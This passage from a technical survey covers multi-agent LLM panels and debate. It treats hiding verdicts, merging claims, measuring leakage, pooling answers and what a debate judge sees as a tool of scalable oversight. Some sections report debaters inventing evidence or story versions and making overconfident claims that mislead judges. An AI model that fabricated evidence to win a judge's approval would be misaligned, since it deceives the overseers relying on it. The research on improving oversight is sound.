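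Wang and Yang (2026) tested a similar format on medical questions in *The Consistency Illusion*. They were concerned that models can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In their example, three agents all recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three conflicting accounts of how it works. Their grounded debate protocol makes each agent pair every claim with a "ground", meaning a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. During the debate, agents must also agree with, disagree with or extend specific claims by their peers.

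The protocol made the reasoning of agents that agreed on an answer more similar. On 500 exam questions, a similarity score with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.835 to 0.912 during grounded debate and fell from 0.801 to 0.787 during standard debate. Grounded debate did not improve accuracy over standard debate. It scored 81.4 percent against 84.2 percent on the exam questions and 39.1 percent against 41.5 percent on a harder set, though neither difference was statistically significant. The agents saw one another's full answers throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how the format would work with verdicts hidden.

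The better reason to separate claims is that people and programs can then find, check and delete them. Wang and Yang looked at the 50 correctly answered exam questions on which the agents' reasoning was least similar. Agents cited conflicting facts in 12 of these cases under the grounded protocol and in 2 under standard debate. This is probably because the format exposed contradictions that were harder to see in looser prose.

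A panel can share facts alone or facts and inferences. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared groups with independent agents that used the same total number of tokens. When each agent held different facts, groups that shared only those facts beat the independent agents, even when the independent agents were counted as correct if any one of them was right. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the margin was about a third. When every agent had the same information, none of the existing methods they tested beat a simple vote by the independent agents. Sharing facts alone is therefore a good choice when agents hold different evidence, but if they have all read the same documents, only their inferences can be new.

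Models can also distort facts as they pass them on. In an experiment in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), agents chose facts by their labels, and a program copied the contents into the message. A panel that works from documents can similarly have models cite a passage and a program quote it.

### Removing verdicts, names and tallies

Model A's message might read: "The operator says the track is finished and test runs start on April 14. Like most forecasters, I'm confident the line will open on time, so I put this at 80 percent." Only the first sentence should reach the other models. The second contains a verdict as a number ("80 percent") and in words ("will open on time"), the model's confidence ("I'm confident"), and a tally of other forecasters' verdicts ("like most forecasters").

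A program can easily and reliably delete a separate answer field, but it will miss verdicts inside the claims. A rule that deletes all numbers would also remove the 90 days of test runs. Another model can edit the text more intelligently, but this takes an extra call, and the model may change a claim's meaning or add its own slant. The safest approach is to have a program delete the answer field, then let a model remove words from the claims but not add any.

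Wu and colleagues tested visible confidence in their logic puzzles because it might speed up agreement but also spread overconfidence, and they found no clear benefit from it. The editor should remove statements of confidence in the conclusion but keep doubts about the evidence, such as "this date comes from an unconfirmed report", because they help readers judge a claim.

The program should keep the names of sources but remove the names of models, because Choi and colleagues found that labels affect whose answer a model favours. It should also shuffle the claims, because a fixed order could let readers work out which ones came from the same model. Anonymity prevents readers from giving more weight to a model with a good record, but the rule that combines the final answers can use such records if they exist.

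### Merging duplicate claims

Models A, B and C all mentioned that the track was finished, and all three got this from the same statement by the operator. After merging, the panel's list looks like this:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| 1. The track is finished. | Operator's statement |
| 2. Test runs will start on April 14. | Operator's statement |
| 3. City hall has booked an opening ceremony for June 20. | Mayor's office |
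| 4. The safety regulator normally requires 90 days of test runs. | Regulator's rules |
| 5. The regulator shortened this period for two of the last eight tram lines. | Regulator's decisions |
| 6. Ninety days from April 14 would end on July 13. | Inference from 2 and 4 |

Without merging, readers would have seen the first claim three times and claims 4 to 6, which came only from model D, once each. They would have learned from the repetition that most of the panel was thinking about the finished track, and one statement would have looked like three pieces of evidence. If two models find the same fact in independent sources, however, the merged claim should list both sources, because independent confirmation makes the fact more likely to be true.

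The editor can also make the mistake of merging claims that look alike but mean different things, such as "the track is finished" and "the line is finished." Contradictory claims must stay separate too, and the editor shouldn't drop a claim because only one model made it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* reports that discussion helped less when agents kept their disagreement to themselves.

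Some designers go further and remove material that looks wrong. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) filtered whole responses between rounds of debate. In one version, the program dropped the responses that the model judged incorrect. In another, it kept only the response with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose wording was most predictable to the model. The remaining responses still included their answers.

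Keeping the most predictable response helped a small model trained for mathematics but hurt a stronger model, QwQ-32B. The small model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 71.2 to 80.2 percent. But one copy of that model scored 77.8 percent without debate, and a vote of six independent attempts scored 82.0 percent, so most of the gain only recovered accuracy that the debate had lost. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 79.2 to 75.0 percent. The filter used about 30 percent fewer tokens than standard debate, while having the model judge every response usually used 13 to 41 percent more.

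Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, object that perplexity measures fluency, not correctness, so a filter based on it can spread fluent mistakes. They instead train a separate agent to choose which peers each model reads, which requires questions with known answers. A panel that already has separate claims can filter more narrowly by checking each claim against its source and removing any that fail.

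### Revising privately

Each model now receives the question, its own documents and the merged list, and gives a new answer that the others can't see. Suppose models A, B, C and D revise their estimates to 35, 40, 65 and 30 percent. The documents given to A and B hadn't mentioned the 90 days of test runs. D's estimate rose slightly because of the ceremony, and C's barely changed.

A designer can add a round of comments before the models revise, as Bao and colleagues did in their method, TrueMAD. They tested whether its gains came just from the additional computation. In one control, the models wrote the same number of general notes, which a program distributed at random. In another, each model criticized its own answer instead of a peer's. TrueMAD's individual answers were on average 2.57 points more accurate than the first control's and 3.19 points more accurate than the second's. Instructing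 the models to evaluate peers critically, without any extra messages, improved standard debate by only about 0.6 points.

Comments also made models better at choosing when to switch answers. In standard debate on competition mathematics, a model with a wrong answer was 0.85 times as likely to correct it as a model with a right answer was to switch to a wrong one. With comments, it was 1.96 times as likely. But TrueMAD takes 68 model calls for four models over five rounds, compared with 20 for a standard debate.

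TrueMAD shows every model all the previous answers, and models that write comments see the answer they are commenting on. A designer could adapt it to an arguments-only exchange by having models comment on numbered claims instead of answers. For example, a model could ask how often the regulator grants a shorter test period. Nobody has tested whether the gains would remain after that change.

### Combining sealed and revised answers

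For forecasts, a simple rule is

final = (1 − w) × sealed median + w × revised median,

where w is the weight on the revised answers. In the tram example the sealed median is 72.5 percent and the revised median is 37.5. With w = 0.8, the panel's forecast is 44.5 percent.

If past questions show how large the errors of the two medians tend to be, the best weight is

w = (σₛ² − ρσₛσᵣ) / (σₛ² + σᵣ² − 2ρσₛσᵣ),

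where σₛ and σᵣ are the typical errors of the sealed and revised medians and ρ is the correlation between those errors. If the errors are 20 and 15 points and the correlation is 0.6, w is 0.83. The combined forecast then has an error of 14.7 points, hardly better than the 15 points of the revised median alone. If the correlation reaches 0.75, the sealed answers deserve no weight.

In the tram example, putting any weight on the sealed median means counting forecasts from three models that didn't know about the test period. Sealed answers are therefore more useful as a record of what the exchange changed, and as a fallback if it goes wrong, than as a way to improve the average. The designer should fix the rule before seeing any answers, because afterwards it's easy to find a weight that supports a preferred result.

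Questions with options need a different rule. *FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) scores every answer a model has given, not just the last. Each model's first answer adds 20 points to the option it chose. In the kth round after that, a model that keeps its answer adds 20/(k + 1) points to it, while a model that switches subtracts 25/(k + 1) from its old answer and adds 30/(k + 1) to its new one. Suppose three models choose A and one chooses B, and one of the three switches to B in the next round. A vote on the latest answers is tied, but the scores are 67.5 for A and 45 for B.

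Free-MAD also tells models that some of their peers may be adversaries and that they should change an answer only if it is clearly wrong. The table shows accuracy after one round of debate with and without each change.

| | Vote on the latest answers | Score every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 54.06% | 61.41% |
| Prompt against conformity | 55.73% | 64.43% |

Most of the gain comes from scoring, and some of that may come from breaking ties, which are common in panels of four. Cui and colleagues did not report a vote on the first answers alone, so we can't tell from the table whether the debate itself helped. When scoring was used, adding the prompt against conformity lowered accuracy on logic and knowledge questions. The models saw one another's answers throughout, but the scoring rule needs only a record of each model's answers, so it would work just as well if those answers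 were hidden from the other models.

### How reasons reveal a verdict

Removing a verdict doesn't always hide it, because an argument usually points toward its conclusion, as InfoDelphi's rationales did. Even a message that names no option may use words that appear in only one option.

A designer can measure how much an edited message reveals about its author's verdict by asking a separate model to guess the verdict from the text. The idea comes from research on the quality of models' explanations. An explanation that only repeats the answer makes that answer easy to predict but explains nothing. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) therefore has one model guess another's answer from the explanation alone, and treats a correct guess as a sign that the explanation reveals the answer.

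When there are four equally common options, a guesser with no information is right 25 percent of the time. A rate near 25 percent means that little is leaking, while a rate of 80 percent means that the verdict is still visible. For other sets of options, a designer can use

leakage = (g − b) / (1 − b),

where g is the guesser's success rate and b is its rate without the edited text. Leakage is 0 when the text doesn't help and 1 when every guess is right. In the example with four options and 80 percent correct guesses, it is (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.73.

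The designer should set the baseline b carefully, because a guesser can often match the author's verdict without using the edited text. If three-quarters of a panel's forecasts are below 50 percent, a guesser that always says "below" is right 75 percent of the time without reading anything. A guesser that sees the question may answer it itself, and its answer will often match the author's verdict because good models often agree. In that case, the designer should run the guesser once with the question alone and once with the question and the edited text, and compare the two rates. If the verdicts are probabilities, the guesser can name a number, and the designer can compare its average error with the average error from always naming the panel's usual forecast.

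Small samples can also mislead. With 100 messages and no leakage, the success rate on four options will usually fall between about 17 and 33 percent, so a rate of 30 percent is no cause for concern.

The merged list is worth testing as well as the individual messages. In the tram example, three of the four first forecasts favoured an opening by June 30, but half the claims in the merged list concern the test period that makes this unlikely. A guesser reading the list would probably get the majority's verdict wrong. Readers still get a view of the evidence from the list, but they can no longer tell from it how the panel voted.

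*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* also notes that an explanation isn't bad just because it leaks. Any strong argument for an answer reveals that answer to a reader who follows it, but that reader has at least considered the argument. The leaks worth removing are those that let a reader skip the reasoning. *RORA* (2024), which presents a later method for scoring explanations, notes that leaked answers tend to be repetitive and circular and can obscure more useful content. To find the leaks worth removing, a designer can remove one sentence at a time and run the guesser again. The designer should cut a restatement of the answer if removing it lowers the guess rate, but should keep real evidence and accept the leak if the rate falls only when that evidence is removed.

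### Reducing what the reasons reveal

Several changes to the format can reduce leakage further, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Have an editor delete restatements | Verdicts in words | One more call per message, and the direction of the evidence still shows |
| Share facts without inferences | The author's interpretation | Readers lose useful deductions, such as the July 13 date |
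| Mix all the claims in one list | Which claims belong together, and so each author's overall position | Long arguments lose their order |
| Require the best case for and against each option | Which side the author favours | Much more text, including arguments the author thinks are wrong |

Requiring an author to argue both sides hides the verdict and also brings out evidence the author would otherwise omit. In the earlier example of selective reasons, it would have brought out the one unfavourable clue.

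However, if models must argue for every option, three of the four cases on a four-option question will defend wrong answers, and plausible arguments for wrong answers have misled models. Giving each side equal space also suggests that the sides are equally strong. A model that has a good reason for one side and none for the other should be able to write "I found no good evidence for this option." That will reveal its verdict, but inventing an argument would be worse. The format is most useful for forecasts and judgments with only two sides and real evidence for both.

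*AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more systematic format called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, originally developed to help analysts avoid bias. The format is a grid with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each possible answer. Each cell records whether the evidence is consistent with the answer, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it. The provisional choice is the answer with the least evidence against it. For example, the finished track is consistent with an opening in either June or August, so it does little to help choose between them. The 90 days of test runs are inconsistent with June unless the regulator makes an exception, so they matter much more.

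In Zhao and colleagues' system, one deciding model reads the other models' proposed answers and fills in the grid. With four open models on the MMLU knowledge test, this method scored 3.2 to 10.3 points higher than simply asking the model to decide. Part of that gain may come from thinking for longer, and the deciding model could see every answer, so the result is evidence about structured judgment, not about hiding verdicts. A panel that wants to hide its verdicts should share the list of evidence and have each model fill in its own grid privately, because anyone who counted the marks in a completed grid could work out which answer that model chose.

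None of these remedies helps much in mathematics, where the derivation reveals the answer, as in the treasure-chest problem. If models shared a method without carrying it out, or stopped halfway, readers would lose the steps they most need to check. It's usually more useful to recalculate each step with a program and send the complete derivation.

### Showing the verdicts afterwards

A panel can hide its verdicts for only part of the exchange. The models first share arguments and privately revise their answers, then see each other's revised answers and revise once more. This lets them judge the arguments before they know what their peers concluded, and they can still learn something from the verdicts that the arguments left out. The program saves the initial answers and both revisions, so it can use the first revision if the second turns out to be worse.

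*MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that each see only part of the evidence, uses a prompt with a similar delay. An agent's first message must ask its partner a question and must not contain a final answer. In one case, an agent had to compare award totals but could see only some of the awards. It could have wrongly assumed that awards missing from its records didn't exist. With the delay, it asked for the missing counts, found totals of 3 and 4, and corrected its answer. This is only one case, and agents can still answer prematurely under this prompt.

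Asking first is especially useful when a model can't tell which of its facts its partner needs. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual with a service decision for each code. The agents could send at most 64 tokens. They answered all 100 questions correctly when the first agent began by asking about its code, but only 74 when the second agent sent as much of the manual as would fit. Asking first didn't help a smaller model, Gemma, which often left the code out of its question.

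Revealing verdicts later requires another round of calls and brings back the risk of conformity, so there should be a reason to do it. If the models already agree after reading the arguments, seeing each other's verdicts can only make them more confident. Revealing verdicts is more useful when the models still disagree, because a verdict that doesn't fit the shared claims may depend on evidence that the model that gave it hasn't stated.

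In the tram example, the revised forecasts were 30, 35, 40 and 65 percent. When the program reveals them, the other models can ask why one forecast is so much higher. Model C then adds a claim it had left out, that city hall booked ceremonies for its last three tram lines only after the regulator had agreed to a date. The four models revise again, to 45, 50, 60 and 40 percent, and the panel's forecast rises from 44.5 to 52.5 percent, using the same weights as before. If model C had offered nothing new, the others would have had little reason to change their forecasts.

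Sometimes a program can make use of verdicts without showing them to the models at all. Suppose the models' private evidence is conditionally independent, and one extra forecast uses only the evidence they all share. If O₁ to Oₙ are the odds that n models report and O₀ is the odds based on the shared evidence alone, the pooled odds are

O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ / O₀ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by O₀ removes the extra copies of the shared evidence. In the earlier example, three models had all read one report worth 4:1, and they reported odds of 8:1, 8:1 and 2:1. The formula gives 8 × 8 × 2 / 4², or 8:1, which is correct. Chu and Shen tested this rule with three agents that each saw a private sensor reading and the result of a shared inspection. With two Qwen models, the rule recovered the exact probability for all 32 combinations of evidence.

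The rule fails when pieces of evidence are meaningful only when combined. In another of their tasks, one agent knew what a customer had ordered, the other knew what the product was like, and the question was whether the product matched the order. Pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave the right answer in all 60. Showing the agents the probabilities wouldn't have given them the missing facts, so a panel with this kind of question should use its extra round to share evidence.

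## What to show the judge of a debate

The judge has to know which positions the organiser assigned in order to follow the debate, but those positions don't reveal what the debating model believes. The designer must decide whether to also show the judge the answer the model gives when asked directly, and how confident it is.

A judge who knows the model's own answer can simply accept it, and this is hard to beat when the model is usually right. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and a judge who forms an independent view rejects a share x of its right answers and a share y of its wrong ones. With two possible answers, the judge is more accurate than the model only if

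y / x > p / (1 − p).

If the model is right 75 percent of the time, a judge can be more accurate than the model only by being more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the judge must be more than 19 times as likely. Hiding the model's answer can therefore lower the judge's accuracy. But a judge who always accepts the answer catches none of the model's mistakes, and Irving and his co-authors proposed debate as a way to catch them.

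### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two debaters a science-fiction story and a question about it. The judge saw the question, two possible answers and three rounds of argument, but not the story. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the text and marked the accurate ones. For comparison, some judges worked with a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Researchers call this consultancy. The table shows the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

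| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Person | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Much of this gain depended on the debaters having a text that the judge lacked. A model that could read the story scored 92.5 percent. Khan and colleagues also warned that without checked quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct.

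*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with language models as judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate beat direct answering for all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article worked better still. On mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage. A judge as capable as the debaters did worse after a debate than when it answered directly.

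Kenton and colleagues also sorted the results by which answer the debating model would have chosen. When that choice was wrong, judges who heard a debate were much more likely to reject it than judges who heard only a single adviser defend it. The judges who heard a debate also rejected somewhat more of the model's right choices. Nobody told the judges which answer the model preferred, so this comparison shows the value of hearing an opposing argument but doesn't test whether hiding a verdict helps.

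### Judges who start with an opinion

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements and gave a confidence score, then read the debate and answered again.

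Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but barely changed after they consulted a single adviser (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). The gain from debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below the 50 percent expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, so there was a lot to correct.

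Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

In another condition, Carro and colleagues used the system prompt to give model judges a true or false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to treat the debate as support for whatever it had been told. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent with a true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the false belief better, and its accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. A system prompt influences a judge more strongly than a note about which answer another model prefers, but the result is a reason to be careful about giving a judge any conclusion before the arguments.

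Discussion among several judges after the debate had mixed results. People's accuracy was 63.0 percent before they talked and 62.2 percent afterwards. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the group's accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion without a required consensus raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. If the judges are people or copies of one model, it is probably better to collect their votes separately, but a large mixed panel of models may judge more accurately after discussion.

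### When people can find out the model's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly and chose the questions so that its guess was right on exactly three of the four.

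Participants first gave their own probability. Half then read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. Before giving a final probability, everyone could question the model freely and press a button to ask it the original question. Participants could therefore easily get the model's guess, although the study didn't show it to them outright.

| | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
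| People before any help | 55% | 51–58% |
| People who only questioned the model | 69% | 65–73% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% | 69–77% |
| The model alone | 75% | – |

Recchia and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance. As they predicted, people moved toward the model's guess, and moved less when the guess was wrong. The researchers also predicted that people with the model's help would beat the model alone, but the two groups together scored 71 percent, significantly below the model's 75. The predicted benefit of reading both arguments did not appear either, since the difference between 69 and 73 percent could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

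When the model's guess was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who hadn't (p < 0.001). This is the result most favourable to showing both arguments, but it was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned the test. People who had read both arguments also deferred less to the model in general. On average, questioning the model multiplied the odds they gave its guess by 2.9, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Someone who started at 50 percent would move to 74 percent after reading both arguments and 83 percent otherwise. Deferring less is a disadvantage when the model is usually right, and the group that read both arguments had the worse Brier score.

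This finding was unplanned, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it. The researchers reviewed 72 conversations in which the participant was right although the model's guess had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so those participants may have followed the model instead of overruling it.

The second study did show people the model's answer. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each one, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a third. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the model. The planned comparison found no benefit from the list. Accuracy was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without it.

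In an exploratory analysis, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. A $15 bonus per correct answer, which some participants received, did not prevent this. Neither did having all participants record their own view before seeing the model's answer, but they did so before reading any evidence, when most of them had little to base a view on.

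Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answer, and they scored 73 percent. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. This is the closest the study comes to comparing a visible verdict with a hidden one, and it suggests that seeing the answer added almost nothing to what people could find themselves. But the group was tiny, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

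### How confident debaters become

A debater's own confidence mostly reflects its role, so it is less useful to pass on than it looks. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran three-round debates on policy questions among ten models that were current in early 2025. After each speech, the debaters privately stated their chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages.

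| Debaters | Opening | Rebuttal | Final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Copies that saw each other's numbers | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

The two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100 percent, but in 61.7 percent of the debates between different models, both debaters ended at 75 percent or more. Making the estimates public did not keep them down. Telling debaters to consider why the opponent might win worked better, limiting the average rise to about 3 points.

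If both debaters tell the judge they are 83% confident in their answers, rescaling the numbers to add up to 100 gives 50 each, which doesn't help the judge decide which answer is right. If one says 90% and the other 75%, the gap may only mean that the first model tends to state higher confidence.

Debaters' forecasts of their own success also measure the wrong thing for a judge who wants the truth, because a debater with a false answer and a strong speech could honestly expect to win. The policy questions had no established right answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether confidence was related to accuracy. A judge should not see these forecasts. Any number the judge does see should be the probability that an answer is correct, taken from a model that hasn't been given a side.

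### Debaters told to win and debaters told to help

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) varied the debaters' goal. Two models discussed whether a GPT-4 response contained an error. They tried to win in the competitive version and to agree in the consensus version. In the collaborative version, they still defended different verdicts, but with instructions to quote evidence, accept the other side's best correct point and name a possible flaw in their own argument. The judge also saw each collaborative debater's verdict and confidence.

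The main measure was the F2 score,

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

where R (recall) is the share of faulty responses that the judge flagged, and P (precision) is the share of flagged responses that really were faulty. F2 penalises a missed error more than a false alarm. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as judge, the average scores were 56.4 for competitive debate, 85.0 for consensus and 86.3 for collaborative debate. Working alone, the two models scored 82.2 and 81.7.

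Chen and colleagues found more invented evidence and overconfident claims in the competitive debates. They also give a theoretical reason why competition doesn't guarantee informative debate. If the judge ignores the debaters, neither gains by being informative, and if neither is informative, the judge is right to ignore them. This is only the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the gains Khan and his co-authors found with checked quotations.

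The results show that competitive debaters led judges to miss many real errors, but not that collaborative debate made judges good at telling faulty responses from sound ones. About 62 percent of the responses contained an error, so a judge who flagged every response without reading it would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.62 and an F2 score of about 89 out of 100, higher than the score for any of the three debates.

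Collaborative debaters also defended their own first verdicts, and the program skipped the debate when those verdicts agreed. Competitive debaters argued over every response, even when both models privately agreed, so a debater's position might not match its own verdict. Skipping the debate when the models agreed improved the competitive scores but left them below the collaborative ones, so the debaters' goal seems to matter as well.

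In a version without checked quotations, hiding the debaters' confidence scores from the judge lowered the average F2 score only slightly, from 86.15 to 86.01. The judge could still see the verdicts, so this comparison did not test the effect of hiding them.

### Choosing what the judge sees, and when

None of these experiments compared judges who saw a model's private verdict with judges who saw the same debate without it. The choice of whether to show the verdict therefore has to rest on indirect evidence and on the purpose of the judge's decision.

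Showing the judge only the arguments is best when the decision will be used to train the model or to look for its mistakes, because a judge who defers to the model would reward whatever answers the model already gives. Leaving out the verdicts lowers accuracy if the model is usually right and the judge can't check the arguments.

Adding a calibrated probability makes more sense when the judge just needs the best available answer. To get the probability, the organiser can ask the model privately before assigning sides, then calibrate its confidence. These probabilities can be informative. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one system that compares pairs of answers and reports only probabilities was right 47.7 percent of the time when its confidence was below 0.6, and 99.1 percent when it was fully confident. But elaborately written wrong answers misled it, and its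 confidence did not reliably reveal those errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested the system, cites such confident errors as a reason not to let any automated judge make important decisions alone.

Calibration is also least reliable on the questions that most need debate. The organiser can calibrate only on questions with known answers, and the model may be overconfident on harder ones that nobody can check.

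The third option is to have the judge read the debate and record a verdict and a probability, then see the model's probability and answer again. Suppose the judge gives A a 60 percent chance, then learns that the model favours B and that its answers at this level of confidence have been right 80 percent of the time. The judge can go back to the arguments for B and look for anything they missed. The first verdict stays on record as a judgment of the arguments, and the organiser can use the second when accuracy matters more.

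This order is the most sensible default if the judge will see the probability at all. It fits Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's finding that people pay less attention to information after hearing others' preferences. It also improves on the second study by Recchia and his co-authors, because the judge commits to a view after reading the evidence instead of before. But a judge who has committed to a view may defend it.

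The organiser can limit the extra step to uncertain cases, letting a judge's confident verdicts stand and showing the model's probability only for the rest. In debates without questions from the judge, Khan and his co-authors kept only the human verdicts given with at least 75 percent confidence. These covered 65 percent of the questions and were 94 percent accurate. In debates run by Carro and her co-authors, which had no hidden text, human verdicts that met the same threshold were only 74 percent accurate, so the organiser would need to set the threshold separately for each kind of question.

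Sometimes the judge is reviewing the verdict itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The organiser can still show that answer beside an alternative, with an argument for each, without saying which one the model gave. This won't work if the judge can guess which it was. Recchia and his co-authors warn that people may defer to the answer they expect a capable model to give, even if nobody has told them the model's answer.

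## Testing whether the exchange helped

Designers can't tell from published results which exchange will suit a new task, so they have to test the protocol on questions from that task with known answers. A transcript readily shows how much the members came to agree and how many changed their answers, but neither is evidence that the exchange helped.

### Agreement and changed answers

Agreement tends to rise whether or not accuracy does. In *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models debate mathematics problems for five rounds and sampled each model's answer several times per round. Disagreement between the two models generally fell in every pairing, including those that did badly. The debates that went well were those in which each model's own answers stayed stable across samples. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams of ten, agreement was as high as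 90.1 percent, although debate was no more accurate than revising alone.

How often a model changes its answer depends heavily on the model and the prompt. When Hao and colleagues showed a model only its earlier answer to each graduate-level science question, it changed 8.8 percent of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7 percent when told to reconsider. On disputed questions from MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers without seeing any peer material, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent.

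### Four arms from the same first answers

A fair test runs every question through four versions of the exchange, in which the models see both verdicts and reasons, only verdicts, only reasons, or neither. All four versions start from the same private first answers, as the three arms in Hao and colleagues' study did, so that a lucky set of first answers can't favour one version.

Every arm, including the reconsideration control, should use the same models, sampling settings, instruction to revise and rule for combining answers. The designer should run the leakage check on the arguments-only messages before the test, because if they reveal the verdicts, that arm becomes a second full exchange.

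Keeping the budget equal takes more care, because members have to read the messages as well as write answers. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied panels in which reading and reasoning share a fixed number of tokens. The room left for reasoning is

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m,

where W is the total, q the length of the question, c a fixed overhead, n the number of members and m the length of one message. Suppose W is 4,000 and the question and overhead take 400. A member of a panel of five that reads four messages of 600 tokens has 1,200 tokens left to think with, while a member in the control has 3,600. The full exchange could then lose simply because its members ran out of room.

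In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) first found debate 1.84 points less accurate than a vote. Some transcripts had exceeded the models' context windows, so the models returned empty answers, which the program marked as wrong. When they reran those debates with larger windows, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. A designer should give every method being compared the same limit on tokens written, make the window large enough for the longest exchange, and count the tokens read as part of the compute used.

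### Separating verdicts from reasons

Suppose the four arms give these accuracies (the figures are invented):

| | Reasons hidden | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts hidden** | 74% | 77% |
| **Verdicts shown** | 75% | 76% |

Compared with the control, verdicts alone add 1 point and reasons alone add 3. If the two effects simply added up, the full exchange would reach 78 percent. It falls 2 points short, and this shortfall is the interaction:

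interaction = full − verdict-only − arguments-only + control = 76 − 75 − 77 + 74 = −2.

The full exchange is a point worse here than the arguments-only exchange, which suggests the verdicts did some harm, perhaps by making members read the arguments less carefully. A negative interaction can also mean that verdicts and reasons partly duplicate each other, but duplication alone would not make the full exchange worse than the arguments-only one.

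The choice between an arguments-only and a full exchange depends on the right-hand column, where there are reasons to read. If visible verdicts helped only when there were no reasons to read, that would not justify a full exchange. The interaction is also harder to measure because it combines four uncertain figures instead of two, so estimating it with the same precision takes about twice as many questions.

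### The vote that needs no exchange

In all four arms, members answer a second time. Taking a vote on their first answers would take less compute. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why debate may not improve on such a vote.

An agent's belief is again a set of weights, one for each option, as in their later work on labels. In each round, the agent reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an option's weight for each agent that chose it. Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer, S the total of its weights and N the number of answers it reads. The weight on the right answer is Sp. If the agents it reads are right with an average probability of p, they add Np to that weight on average, so the expected new belief is

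(Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so p, their belief in the right answer, is 60 percent. If all five answer correctly, p rises to 80 percent, and if all five answer wrongly, it falls to 30 percent. Its expected value over all possible outcomes is still 60 percent.

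The vote can get worse even though the average belief stays the same. In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3 percent of the time, and a vote after one exchange is right 66.7 percent of the time. After the exchange, all five members have updated on the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together. This raises the chance that two members agree from 52 to 54 percent.

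The result assumes that the agents a member reads are, on average, as likely to be right as the member itself. This holds for identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail in a mixed panel or when members read only some of their peers. The result also assumes that right and wrong answers add the same weight. Reasons therefore play no part in the model, so it describes either a verdict-only exchange or a full exchange in which members count the answers without checking the arguments.

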